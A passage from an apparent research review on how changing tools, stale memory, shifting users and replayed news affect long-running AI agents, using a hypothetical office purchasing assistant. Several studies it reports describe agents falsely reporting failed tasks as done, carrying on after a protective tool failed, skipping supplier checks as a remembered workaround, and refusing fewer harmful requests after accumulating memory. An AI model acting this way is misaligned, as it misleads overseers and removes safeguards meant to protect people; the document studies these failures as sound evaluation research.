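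Many changes are hard to see from outside. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so this comparison couldn't measure changes in what the tools do. *ProbeID* (2026) tested tools directly by repeating the same calls to 59 of them after 24 hours. Four gave results that had changed by more than their normal variation, but three of those belonged to a weather server, whose results are expected to change.

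All these figures come from a young ecosystem of mostly free, community-built servers. They are a reasonable starting point for a simulated office, but I-beam suppliers and office-furniture firms may update their systems on quite different schedules.

### Which changes make agents worse?

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from 123 servers with 1,272 tools. A language model, acting as the developer, edited the servers' code, choosing one of 11 kinds of edit in each round. Twelve models attempted the same 201 tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of edits, and after five rounds, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only about 5%. Three open-weight models scored slightly higher after the edits, but two of them had scored so low on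 the original servers that the edits had little performance to disrupt.

The harmful edits were mostly additions and rewordings. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, adding one and rewriting related descriptions by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, while replacing a tool or pruning its fields slightly raised it. These estimates are rough, because Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally when several edits affected the same server. In one case of harmful rewording, an agent had found every morning train from Beijing to Shanghai by entering the two cities. After an edit added to the description that another tool could supply station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest. Its original request would presumably still have worked.

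The main comparison used agents with no experience of the original tools, so the drop doesn't involve stale memory. Part of it may also come from the tasks, which Liu and colleagues wrote for the original servers and checked there. On a subset of tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current server versions and 6.63 with real older ones, so going back in time lowered scores about as much as going forward.

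Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, take more care to change everything that depends on a tool. Their method, ProEvolve, represents an online shop as a graph. Each node is a type of information, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and each link is a relation between two types or a tool that leads from one to the other. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system then updates the affected data, schemas, code and tests. The shop goes through three kinds of change in order:

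- Additions bring in a new capability with everything it needs. "Buy now, pay later", for example, needs financing records, eligibility rules and new checkout tools.
- Shortcuts provide a direct tool for something that used to take several steps.
- Removals take away tools or access to data, and keep another route open where a task requires one.

Li and colleagues measured success as the share of a task's stages that the agent completed. GPT-5's score rose from 0.56 in the original shop to 0.65 after additions and 0.77 after shortcuts, then fell to 0.45 after removals. It made 8.1 tool calls per task in the original shop and 20.6 after removals, as it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Three of the other four models also ended below their starting scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended slightly above its starting score.

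In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, adding tools hurt performance and removing them did little harm. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, additions often helped and removals clearly harmed most models. The designs probably explain the difference. Liu and colleagues kept the tasks fixed, so a new tool was usually a distraction, and their simulated developer moved a removed tool's essential functions into another tool. Li and colleagues drew new tasks from each version of the shop, so new tools were useful and removals took away real capabilities. GPT-5's fall from 0.56 to 0.45 therefore reflects different tasks as well as different tools. When designing an accelerated run, the number of edited tools is a poor measure of how large the drift is. It matters more whether the edits affect the routes that the agent's tasks depend on.

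### When experience is worse than none

Li and colleagues also gave agents memories from earlier versions of the shop, either as raw records of past interactions or as written summaries. The table shows success after removals, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Model | No memory | Raw records | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.45 (20.6) | 0.41 (7.6) | 0.53 (10.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 (4.4) | 0.36 (2.3) | 0.34 (6.6) |
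| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 (7.3) | 0.37 (6.9) | 0.52 (13.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 (7.4) | 0.38 (6.9) | 0.19 (2.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 (3.9) | 0.33 (3.0) | 0.44 (5.0) |

With raw records, all five models made fewer calls, but four succeeded less often. GPT-5 stopped its long series of retries but still did slightly worse, so it mostly failed after fewer calls.

The exceptions are substantial. Summaries helped GPT-5 and DeepSeek after removals. Averaged over all four versions, DeepSeek did better with either kind of memory, though it made more calls. Claude Opus 4.5 did very slightly better with raw records on the same average. In a smaller airline-booking test, raw records raised Opus's success rate after removals from 0.27 to 0.43, while summaries lowered it to 0.20. Li and colleagues suspect that summaries overgeneralise about which tools are available.

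In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task successfully on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or, without being told, the other one. Agents in a third group had no earlier task. The final tasks were identical, so the groups differed only in whether the agent's experience was current, outdated or absent.

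When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning (for example, that priority runs from 1 to 4), agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Valid experience raised that to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. Experimenters whose test world never changes can see only the first two results. They would conclude that memory always helps, much as the policy of keeping every interaction does better in an office that never changes.

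Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents without experience succeeded in 88–100%. The 49% came from cases where the model's current schema listed the new field. In about half of those cases, the agent wrote "attendees" after reading a definition that contained "guests".

At most 6% of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was valid, while 70–100% of inexperienced agents did so when they needed it. The failure occurred with conversation history, memory files, retrieved notes and stored skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. An accelerated run of 2,600 interactions with unchanging tools therefore provides nearly ideal conditions for learning not to check the documentation, but it never includes the tool update that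 would expose this habit.

Announcing the update barely helped. Reading the result back after each action helped more, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that models repaired 78% of outdated stored skills in one attempt when told exactly which assumption had failed, but 10% when told only that the skill was outdated.

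Some studies found that memory helps, or at least does no harm:

- Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory module, and its score on the most heavily edited servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71.
- *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) also reports that memory produced several of the largest gains as a tool catalogue expanded, but adding explicit tool details to one memory system cut success from 36.9% to 30.3%.
- Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small model outdated shopping procedures and found none of the predicted errors in 32 trials, where each prompt contained all the current information needed.

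These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' findings. Liu and colleagues' simulated developer had instructions to keep old calls working, and a growing catalogue doesn't necessarily invalidate old methods. Cao's model had nothing to look up. Memory seems to do the most damage when an old call appears to work but doesn't, and the agent has to take extra steps to discover the failure.

### Calls that run and do the wrong thing

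Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept outdated calls without returning an error. This makes their test severe but plausible, since they cite tests of live services in which four of five endpoints ignored an unknown field. In their own experiment, with complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done. An experimenter who relies on the agent's final message, or on whether the call returned an error, would record almost all of these failures as successes. The simulated office therefore needs its own record of who actually received what.

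Repairing an old procedure can produce the same kind of failure. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in the programming systems Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. One change made a priority appear as the number 3 instead of a word. Another made a sum more accurate, so it no longer matched the totals already in a ledger. Of all the wrong repairs that the researchers' menu of code fragments allowed, 41% passed a check on typical inputs. Adding a single unusual input, chosen from the release notes, cut this to 6.5%.

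That remedy worked less well when a stronger model wrote whole programs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but of the wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% passed the typical check and 48% still passed with the unusual input added.

A wrong repair is especially troublesome in memory because the agent has just revised the procedure and seen it run, so the record looks recent and successful. A memory system that lowers its confidence in facts as they age, like Springdrift's, would give this record more weight than the older note it replaced. If the agent then uses the procedure every week, its log will accumulate runs that seem to confirm the repair.

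### Does any of this change an agent's values?

All these experiments on changing tools measure competence. An agent that writes "attendees" when it should write "guests" has an outdated belief about a calendar tool, but its priorities may be unchanged. Outdated memories of tools could plausibly lead to value drift, but this is still a hypothesis.

Suppose the office requires the assistant to check every new supplier against a list of approved firms. In week 6 the checking tool fails for three days. Someone urgently needs safety gloves, so the assistant orders them without the check and writes down the procedure that worked. Engineers then repair the tool, but the note remains. Du points out that repeated summarising tends to remove rare details, so by week 20 the note might omit the outage and read only "ordering directly is faster". If the assistant then begins to skip other checks that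 never failed, it has turned a workaround for one outage into a general priority of speed over checking.

Separate studies support parts of this story. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that after a protective tool failed, agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents reused old methods without checking whether the reasons for them still held. One note about an old method, among many other memories, might be enough to mislead an agent, since Dabas and colleagues found that stored preferences distorted tool calls even when they made up a small fraction of the memories an agent retrieved.

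There is also evidence that accumulated experience can make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45% after it built up a memory of strategies, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that household agents behaved less safely when they retrieved seven or nine past experiences than when they retrieved one or three, although every stored experience was harmless. Neither result depends on a change in the agents' tools.

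Tool changes give an agent new choices, so they could also reveal priorities that had shifted earlier. The new safety catalogue did this for the assistant that always bought the cheapest option. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined 580 tool updates that kept every old call valid, and found that 412 of them widened what a call could contain. One update let an agent choose which command interpreter would run its instructions.

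No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, from a broken check to a remembered workaround to a lasting change in priorities. A direct test would break a check, let the agent find a workaround, then repair the check and tell the agent that it works again. If the agent goes back to using the check, it had only stale knowledge. If it knows the check works but still skips it, or starts skipping unrelated checks, that would be much better evidence of value drift, provided that a matched agent whose check never broke doesn't do the same. Researchers could then test whether using the workaround more often before the update makes the habit harder to break, and whether a different base model would interpret the same memory note in the same way.

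## Do users change, or do new users replace them?

The people an agent serves can change as much in half a year as its tools do. A colleague who asked only for prices in January may want advice by June, or may have left the company and been replaced by someone with different habits. Average usage figures can look identical in both cases, but designers of an accelerated run have to choose between altering their simulated users and replacing them. An agent with persistent memory will probably handle the two differently.

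### One shift, two possible causes

Suppose ten colleagues send the purchasing assistant equal numbers of requests, and 60% of the requests are for the cheapest option. Six months later, the figure is 40%. All ten may have gone from 60% to 40%. Or five may have left and been replaced by people who ask for the cheapest option 20% of the time, while the other five still ask for it 60% of the time.

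Let *w*ᵢ be person *i*'s share of all requests, and *s*ᵢ the share of that person's requests that are for the cheapest option. The overall figure is Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, and its change between two dates splits exactly into

Σ *w̄*ᵢ Δ*s*ᵢ + Σ *s̄*ᵢ Δ*w*ᵢ,

where Δ marks the difference between the dates and a bar marks their average. The sum containing Δ*s* measures how much individuals have changed, and the sum containing Δ*w* measures change in who is asking. Someone present on only one date counts as unchanged, so leavers and newcomers affect only the Δ*w* sum. When all ten colleagues change, the Δ*s* sum is −0.2 and the Δ*w* sum is zero. When five successors arrive, it is the other way round.

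If newcomers take over a fraction *q* of the requests, and their requests differ from the leavers' by a total variation distance *d*, the overall distribution of requests moves by *qd*. In this example, that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The changes in the two offices affect the assistant's notes differently. If everyone has changed, each note about a colleague is partly out of date, but that colleague is still there to correct it. If five people have left, the notes about the other five are as accurate as before, but the assistant has no information about the newcomers. A note that records only "this office wants the cheapest option" is misleading in both offices.

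### Copilot's users kept their habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared individual and population change directly. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, and separately sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day. To catch people near their first conversation, they left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months. A language model then sorted the conversations into nine types of task. The daily samples changed quite a lot:

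| Type of task | First ten days | Last ten days | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 62.4% | 49.2% | −13.2 |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | −3.6 |
| Gathering information for a larger task | 12.7% | 19.2% | +6.5 |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | +5.5 |
| The other five types together | 13.5% | 18.3% | +4.8 |

Individual users changed very little. Over a user's time with Copilot, their messages became 6–10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and the share of tasks completed rose by 0–2%. Across the whole user population, both measures changed about three times as much. The least active users showed no significant change in the types of task they brought, and users at every level of activity tried fewer types over time.

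New users accounted for the difference between the earlier and later populations. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to develop new habits, and grouped them by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier starters in the same way that the later population differed from the earlier one. Heavy users also differed from light users from the beginning, and this difference was about ten times as large as the change in individual users.

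These averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. One user's complete change would affect an office assistant with ten users, even if another user's opposite change cancelled it out in the average. The daily samples also exclude everyone who was already using Copilot early in the year. If their habits were equally stable, including them would have made the population shift smaller.

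### From task shares to a drift rate

When a distribution changes, the total variation distance equals the sum of all the falls, since every fall in one category is a rise somewhere else. The two falls in the Copilot table add up to 0.132 + 0.036 = 0.168. Some of the other five types may also have fallen while the rest rose, so 0.168 is a minimum for these nine categories. If the purchasing assistant's requests shifted by the same amount over 2,600 interactions, the rate would be

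0.168 / 2,600 ≈ 0.000065 per interaction.

That rate is about two-thirds of the 0.0001 assumed for the assistant, and would lengthen its best memory window from 292 interactions to about 390. The true rate could easily be higher, because the nine categories are too broad to show changes within them (for example, from questions about football to questions about tax), and comparing two dates misses changes that reversed between them.

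It could also be lower. Anthropic's June *Economic Index* report (2026) found that personal use of its Claude chatbot rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The first ten days of the Copilot study contained two weekend days and the last ten contained four. If Copilot's tasks vary over the week as much as Claude's, the two extra weekend days alone could account for about 0.03 of the 0.168.

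The type of deployment matters more than either correction. A public chatbot gains new users all the time, but an office assistant may serve the same ten people for years. If individual task mixes drift a third as fast as the population's, the office assistant's drift rate would be about 0.00002, close to the rate at which keeping every note becomes the better policy. Task shares also measure only virtual drift.

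### Newer and older users elsewhere

Habits may be less fixed on other services than on Copilot. On ChatGPT, messages unrelated to work rose from about half of all messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Some of this shift could still come from work-focused users leaving.

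OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and even a person with fixed habits would raise it by occasionally doing something rare. The doubling is therefore compatible with Copilot's users trying fewer types of task in each later part of their history.

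Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index* report compared Claude users by how long ago they had joined. Personal conversations made up 44% of use among the newest users and 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. People who had joined at least six months earlier also had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or 4 points after adjusting for the task, country, model and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing. But early adopters may have been different from the start, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the comparison was made.

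Over the three months before that comparison, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of all Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this partly to an influx of casual users. But replacing every user who had been on Claude for a year with a new one would add only 6 percentage points, so a shift toward newer users probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% over the same period, partly because of school holidays, which raised the share of everything else. A simulation could also include students who leave in December and return in January, since they shift the mix of uses without changing or being replaced.

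More recent data don't settle the question. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and divides users by age, region and type of first name, but not by when they joined.

### Learning from one group and serving another

New users might do no harm if a model trained on old users' conversations served everyone equally well. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with a method they call LENS. They used English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service, along with the responses from OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned each of three small base models on 27 different selections of this data, making 81 models. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples.

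Each model then answered prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different region, with 192 such settings in all. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of an otherwise similar model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons lost by the model trained on data from a different source.

| What differed | Settings | Lost | Won |
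|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% |
| User group (early or late adopters, light or heavy users) | 56 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, the mean of the three loss rates. A loss rate measures how often a model's answers lose a comparison, so this is not a 73% fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse would have a loss rate of 100%. Two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. For the comparisons across time, that would give a loss rate of about 41%, so the measured 44% is a small effect.

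The figures for user groups look much worse than those for the passage of time, but the comparisons weren't alike, so it's unclear how much more damage replacing users does.

In the tests across time, the two models had learned from similar material, because the competing model's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones. In the tests across user groups, their training data came from entirely different people. Prompts from different user groups were no less similar than prompts from different periods. They scored 0.61 and 0.54 respectively on MAUVE, a measure of similarity between collections of text that runs from 0 to 1, while random samples scored 0.96.

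WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resemble Copilot's most active users more than its ordinary ones. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's. Many WildChat prompts are also copies of a template. To illustrate a trend towards longer, more structured prompts, Seegmiller and Preum use a set of instructions for writing Midjourney image prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson counted 145,547 copies of a very similar template in a larger version of WildChat. Part of the apparent change in how people write may therefore come from a few people running scripts.

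### What people confide

When users move from looking up facts to drafting text, the change mostly tests an agent's skill. Changes in what users disclose, and in whether they treat the agent as a person, have more to do with its values. For example, if a colleague mentions an illness while ordering a chair, the agent has to decide what to write down, whom to tell and whether the illness should affect later orders.

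*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, with about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of participants who disclosed personal data in a given month rose from 60–70% early on to more than 90% later. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

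Monthly figures like these can rise just because people chat more. Participants disclosed something personal in 35% of conversations overall. At that rate, a person who has three conversations a month has a 73% chance of disclosing something at least once, and a person who has six has a 92% chance. But the companion role's average share of each participant's messages also rose, from 5.7% to 9.1%, which higher volume alone wouldn't explain.

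The participants' own language changed less. They used wording that suggested a human listener, such as "please" or "you", in 20–30% of messages throughout. ChatGPT's use of humanlike language about itself rose from 30% to around 60%. The share of conversations in which participants followed one of its suggestions also rose, from about 11% to almost 50%. Some of the growth in companionship may therefore be a response to the chatbot. An experimenter who wants to simulate only outside change shouldn't script that growth, because the agent under test might cause it again and it would be counted twice.

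Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so we can learn little from their results about people who tried ChatGPT and left. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, set no such minimum for their 1,252 participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which people expressed themselves, rather than asked for information or a piece of work, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also rose within individual users, which is good evidence that people can change how they use a chatbot, even if Copilot's users mostly didn't.

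Who leaves can matter as much as how people change. Phang, Lampe et al. (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If one of ten coworkers does most of the confiding, that person's departure could suddenly end most of these conversations. A simulation in which all ten confide equally would not reproduce that sudden drop.

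### Notes about people who have left

When the cost-minded manager leaves in week 11, the purchasing assistant's notes about that manager could affect the quality-minded successor in several ways. If every note names the person it describes, the assistant can ignore the old ones, and the new manager only has to teach it their preferences from scratch. If repeated summarising has turned "the manager wants the cheapest chair" into "we buy the cheapest chair", the assistant will treat the old manager's preference as office policy, even though nobody there still holds it. And if the old manager once explained an expensive chair order by mentioning a back problem, the assistant might reveal the back problem when the successor asks about the chair.

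Changes in how people write could make such notes more influential. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action outright fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of the fall came from longer conversations, where people can write "continue", but among opening prompts the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić point out that they can't tell whether existing users changed how they write or new users write differently. An assistant that receives "chairs for the meeting room" instead of "order the cheapest chairs for the meeting room" has to infer what to do and which chairs to choose, and its memory is an obvious source for both.

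Neither LENS nor the usage studies tested how an agent's memory of departed users affects newcomers. LENS comes closest, but it used a fine-tuned model, which can't disregard its training the way an agent can ignore a stored note. Dabas and colleagues found that agents apply stored preferences to irrelevant tasks. This makes it plausible that agents would also apply departed users' preferences to newcomers, though the experiment didn't replace the user.

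A fairly small experiment could test this by giving three copies of the assistant the same notes from the first ten weeks. In the first copy, the manager stays and keeps the same preferences. In the second, the manager stays but starts to prefer quality. In the third, a successor who prefers quality replaces the manager. From week 11, the manager who changed and the successor would send identical requests except for the name. If the assistant adapts to one faster than the other, the difference must come from how it connects its notes to people. A fourth copy, which works for the successor but starts with no notes, would show whether the old notes help or hurt.

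To distinguish value drift from stale memory, the researchers would also need to include requests from colleagues whose preferences never changed, and choices that neither manager mentioned, such as whether to check a new supplier's safety record.

Replacing users is a reasonable default for simulating a change in the wider population's mix of tasks, but gradual individual change is better supported when people start to confide more. The formula *qd*, where *q* is the newcomers' share of requests and *d* is how much their requests differ from the leavers', helps to set how much replacement is needed. If *d* is 0.5, newcomers must account for about a third of all requests to reproduce the Copilot shift of 0.168. In an office of ten, that means replacing three or four people. Each replacement is a sudden change for the assistant, even though the office-wide average moves slowly.

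## What do moving news and norms do to an agent and to the measurement of its values?

In week 15 of the purchasing assistant's half-year, the forced-labour report turns most staff against the factory that makes the office chairs. The news has changed a norm, meaning any shared or written expectation of how the assistant should behave. Researchers can feed dated news to an agent fairly easily, provided its base model hasn't already learned what happened next. Changing norms are harder to handle because they alter the standard for judging whether the agent's values have drifted.

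### Three months of news, one day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by replay, feeding them dated real records in their original order. The agents had to predict world events from January to March 2026, after their base models' training data ended.

The run starts on a simulated 24 December 2025. The agent can search about 7.1 million news articles published by then, and another 244,000 become available on the dates they were originally published. The agent also receives 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. Goel and colleagues used language models to write the questions from Al Jazeera articles. They started with more than 10,000 articles and discarded most of the candidate questions, including those a model could answer from evidence published before January.

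The environment requires only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving on to the next day. The agent can revise a forecast until the question closes. Each new day brings new articles and the answers to any questions that events have settled. The agent can also keep notes in files, which matter because a run is too long to fit in the base model's context window. GPT 5.5 used about 12.4 million tokens in one run.

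A forecast gives probabilities to as many as five named outcomes, and the probabilities can add up to less than 1. The Brier skill score for a question is

1 − Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the agent gave to outcome *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. The sum includes the true outcome even if the agent didn't name it.

On the project's website, Goel and colleagues show one of GPT 5.5's forecasts for Nepal. It gave Balendra Shah a probability of 0.34, and four other candidates 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast scores

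1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 1 − 0.491 = 0.509.

If none of the five had won, it would have scored −0.171, which is worse than the 0 given for making no forecast.

GPT 5.5 did best of the five models. By the end of the run, the outcome it rated most likely was correct for 25% of the questions. That is far better than guessing, since the questions don't come with a list of answers. But GPT 5.5 was often overconfident, and it gave 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 0.5. The open-weight models scored below zero in their standard set-ups.

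The published FutureSim results stop at GPT 5.5, and AI forecasting has improved since then. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tested newer models between June and August 2026 on 2,386 questions, using a stored copy of the web. Claude Opus 5 had an average error score of 0.120, compared with 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.135 for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a live tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. These results make the 25% figure a poor guide to what current models can forecast. FutureSim is still informative about how months of an agent's own notes affect its forecasts, which neither of the newer results isolates.

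### Notes that harden into facts

Goel and colleagues saw agents treat the explanations and lessons in their own notes as fact, and then make overconfident mistakes. They report cases across several models but not how often this happened. In the office, the assistant might write "the chair supplier seems reliable" as a guess in week 2 and rely on it as a fact in week 16.

Agents also found it hard to abandon a bad start. In another experiment, every agent began with the first-day forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. The agents had three months of news and received feedback that their forecasts were scoring below zero, yet none raised the score to zero. GPT 5.5 had scored well above zero starting from its own first forecasts.

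All three models in that comparison made worse forecasts when they couldn't write or reread notes. When a search found only weak or outdated evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without them tended to switch to a plausible but unsupported answer.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) also found, in *ForecastGym*, that memory mainly made an agent's forecasts steadier. Agents that rewrote their notes at each step were about as accurate as agents that reread all the evidence so far, and had half as much text to read. But the questions stayed open for two weeks at most, and agents made only two to seven forecasts on each, so errors in the notes had little time to build up. Another replay environment, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), allows this comparison by having the agent either keep a "belief notebook" or start each forecast afresh.

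Goel and colleagues also ran a version of FutureSim in which no new articles arrived after the first day. GPT 5.5's final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when it received daily news. It kept revising its forecasts without new evidence, and the revisions raised the probabilities of the answers it had already rated most likely. Its Brier skill score ended below zero.

This is good evidence that cutting off outside information can exaggerate one kind of drift. But the drift was in confidence rather than values, and the questions were about a world that kept changing after the articles stopped. In a simulated office where the right answers don't change, an assistant that grew steadily more confident would look reliable.

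Forecasts also show what an agent believes rather than what it cares about. The purchasing assistant could correctly predict that staff will object to the chairs and still order them.

### Why replay suits a forecaster better than a buyer

Replay works in FutureSim because an agent's forecasts can't affect events such as who became prime minister of Nepal. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly for this reason. If an agent's actions could affect events, the researchers would have had to simulate what would have happened instead.

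Suppose researchers replay the office's real emails to a new purchasing assistant. In the record, the old assistant bought a $90 chair, and two days later a colleague complained that it was uncomfortable. The new assistant buys a $200 chair and receives the same complaint. If it then notes that colleagues dislike the $200 chair, it has learned something false, because the complaint was about the chair the old assistant chose.

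Mismatches like this would appear quickly. If the new assistant chooses differently in 5% of interactions, independently each time, it has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of matching the record for a whole week of 100 interactions.

A small office's purchases don't affect what newspapers print, so researchers could replay the news on its original dates and simulate the replies of colleagues and suppliers. This wouldn't work for a trading agent whose orders were large enough to move the recorded prices.

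### When the agent already knows the ending

Replaying old news is a fair test only if the agent doesn't know what happened next. Later information can leak into the simulation through the agent's search tool or the base model's training.

Search tools can leak future information even when researchers restrict them by date. In a trial of FutureSim with the Brave search service, an agent on a simulated 30 January searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. One result was a page dated 9 January that named all three medallists from the race on 8 February. Presumably somebody had updated the page after the race without changing its date.

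Tao and colleagues measured this problem by rerunning their searches after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the results nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions. A search engine's ranking can also leak the outcome, because later events may move an old page up the results. Tao and colleagues avoid both problems by recording what four search services return while each question is still open, then replaying those results afterwards. Goel and colleagues used an archive of news pages saved on known dates and blocked all other web access.

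Leakage through training is harder to block. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) attributes it to text written between the simulated date and the later date on which the model's training data ends. That text reflects what happened, so training on it can teach a model an outcome even if the model never saw the question. *TEMPO* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary contamination, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. Searching the training data for copies of the questions therefore wouldn't rule out this leakage.

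In the office, leakage could spoil the test of how the assistant responds to the forced-labour report. If the base model's training data includes the report, the assistant may avoid the factory from week 1 and so show no change in week 15. The researchers might then conclude that news has no effect on its values, when the model had learned the news in training, before the run began.

The simplest remedy is to use only events from after the training data ends, as Goel and colleagues did, but this delays testing of new models. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so researchers couldn't give it a complete 26-week replay of later events until the end of November, even though the run itself might take only two days. Questions about events that are still in the future can't have answers in the training data, as Epoch AI notes of the forecasting test ForecastBench, but they run at the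 speed of the real world, so the experiment isn't accelerated.

The official end date of a model's training data only roughly indicates what the model knows. FutureSearch asked Opus 5 about five events from May 2026, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none of them right. Its knowledge seemed to fade around March. FutureSearch also found no unusual number of near-certain forecasts, which is some evidence that outcomes hadn't leaked. These checks can't rule out that a model with more recent background knowledge may know better what to search for, which could distort comparisons between base models of different ages.

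The other main remedy is to train a model only on text from before the simulated date. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes this method as secure, but requiring a lot of computing power and clearly dated documents. It also has a drawback for research on value drift, because the resulting model isn't the one companies deploy, and its values may drift differently.

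Researchers can also try to detect leakage or correct for it. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation of its forecast into claims and checks when each one became knowable. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimates how much leakage has lowered a model's measured error, so that researchers can adjust the score. That adjustment requires questions with known outcomes, so researchers can't use it for choices such as which chair an office should buy.

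### How norms change

Norms change in different ways. A law usually takes effect on a date known in advance. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, for example, and it applied from 25 May 2018. A company can change its own policy overnight. Public attitudes often shift with no clear start date and nothing in writing, as the staff's attitude to the chair factory does.

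An AI vendor's policies can also change the rules for an office whose own policies stay the same. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a 30-day data retention policy among the complaints about Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic addressed with Claude Opus 5. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may have changed how the vendor handled its purchasing records.

Some of the best-documented changes are in the rules that developers publish for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates in just over eleven months:

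| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New principles for agents: act only within an agreed scope, and limit and disclose side effects |
| 27 October 2025 | Wider mental-health guidance, covering signs of delusion and mania; a new section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles for conversations with users aged 13 to 17 |
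| 18 August 2026 | Clearer principles on relational interactions with teenagers; a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance for older models |

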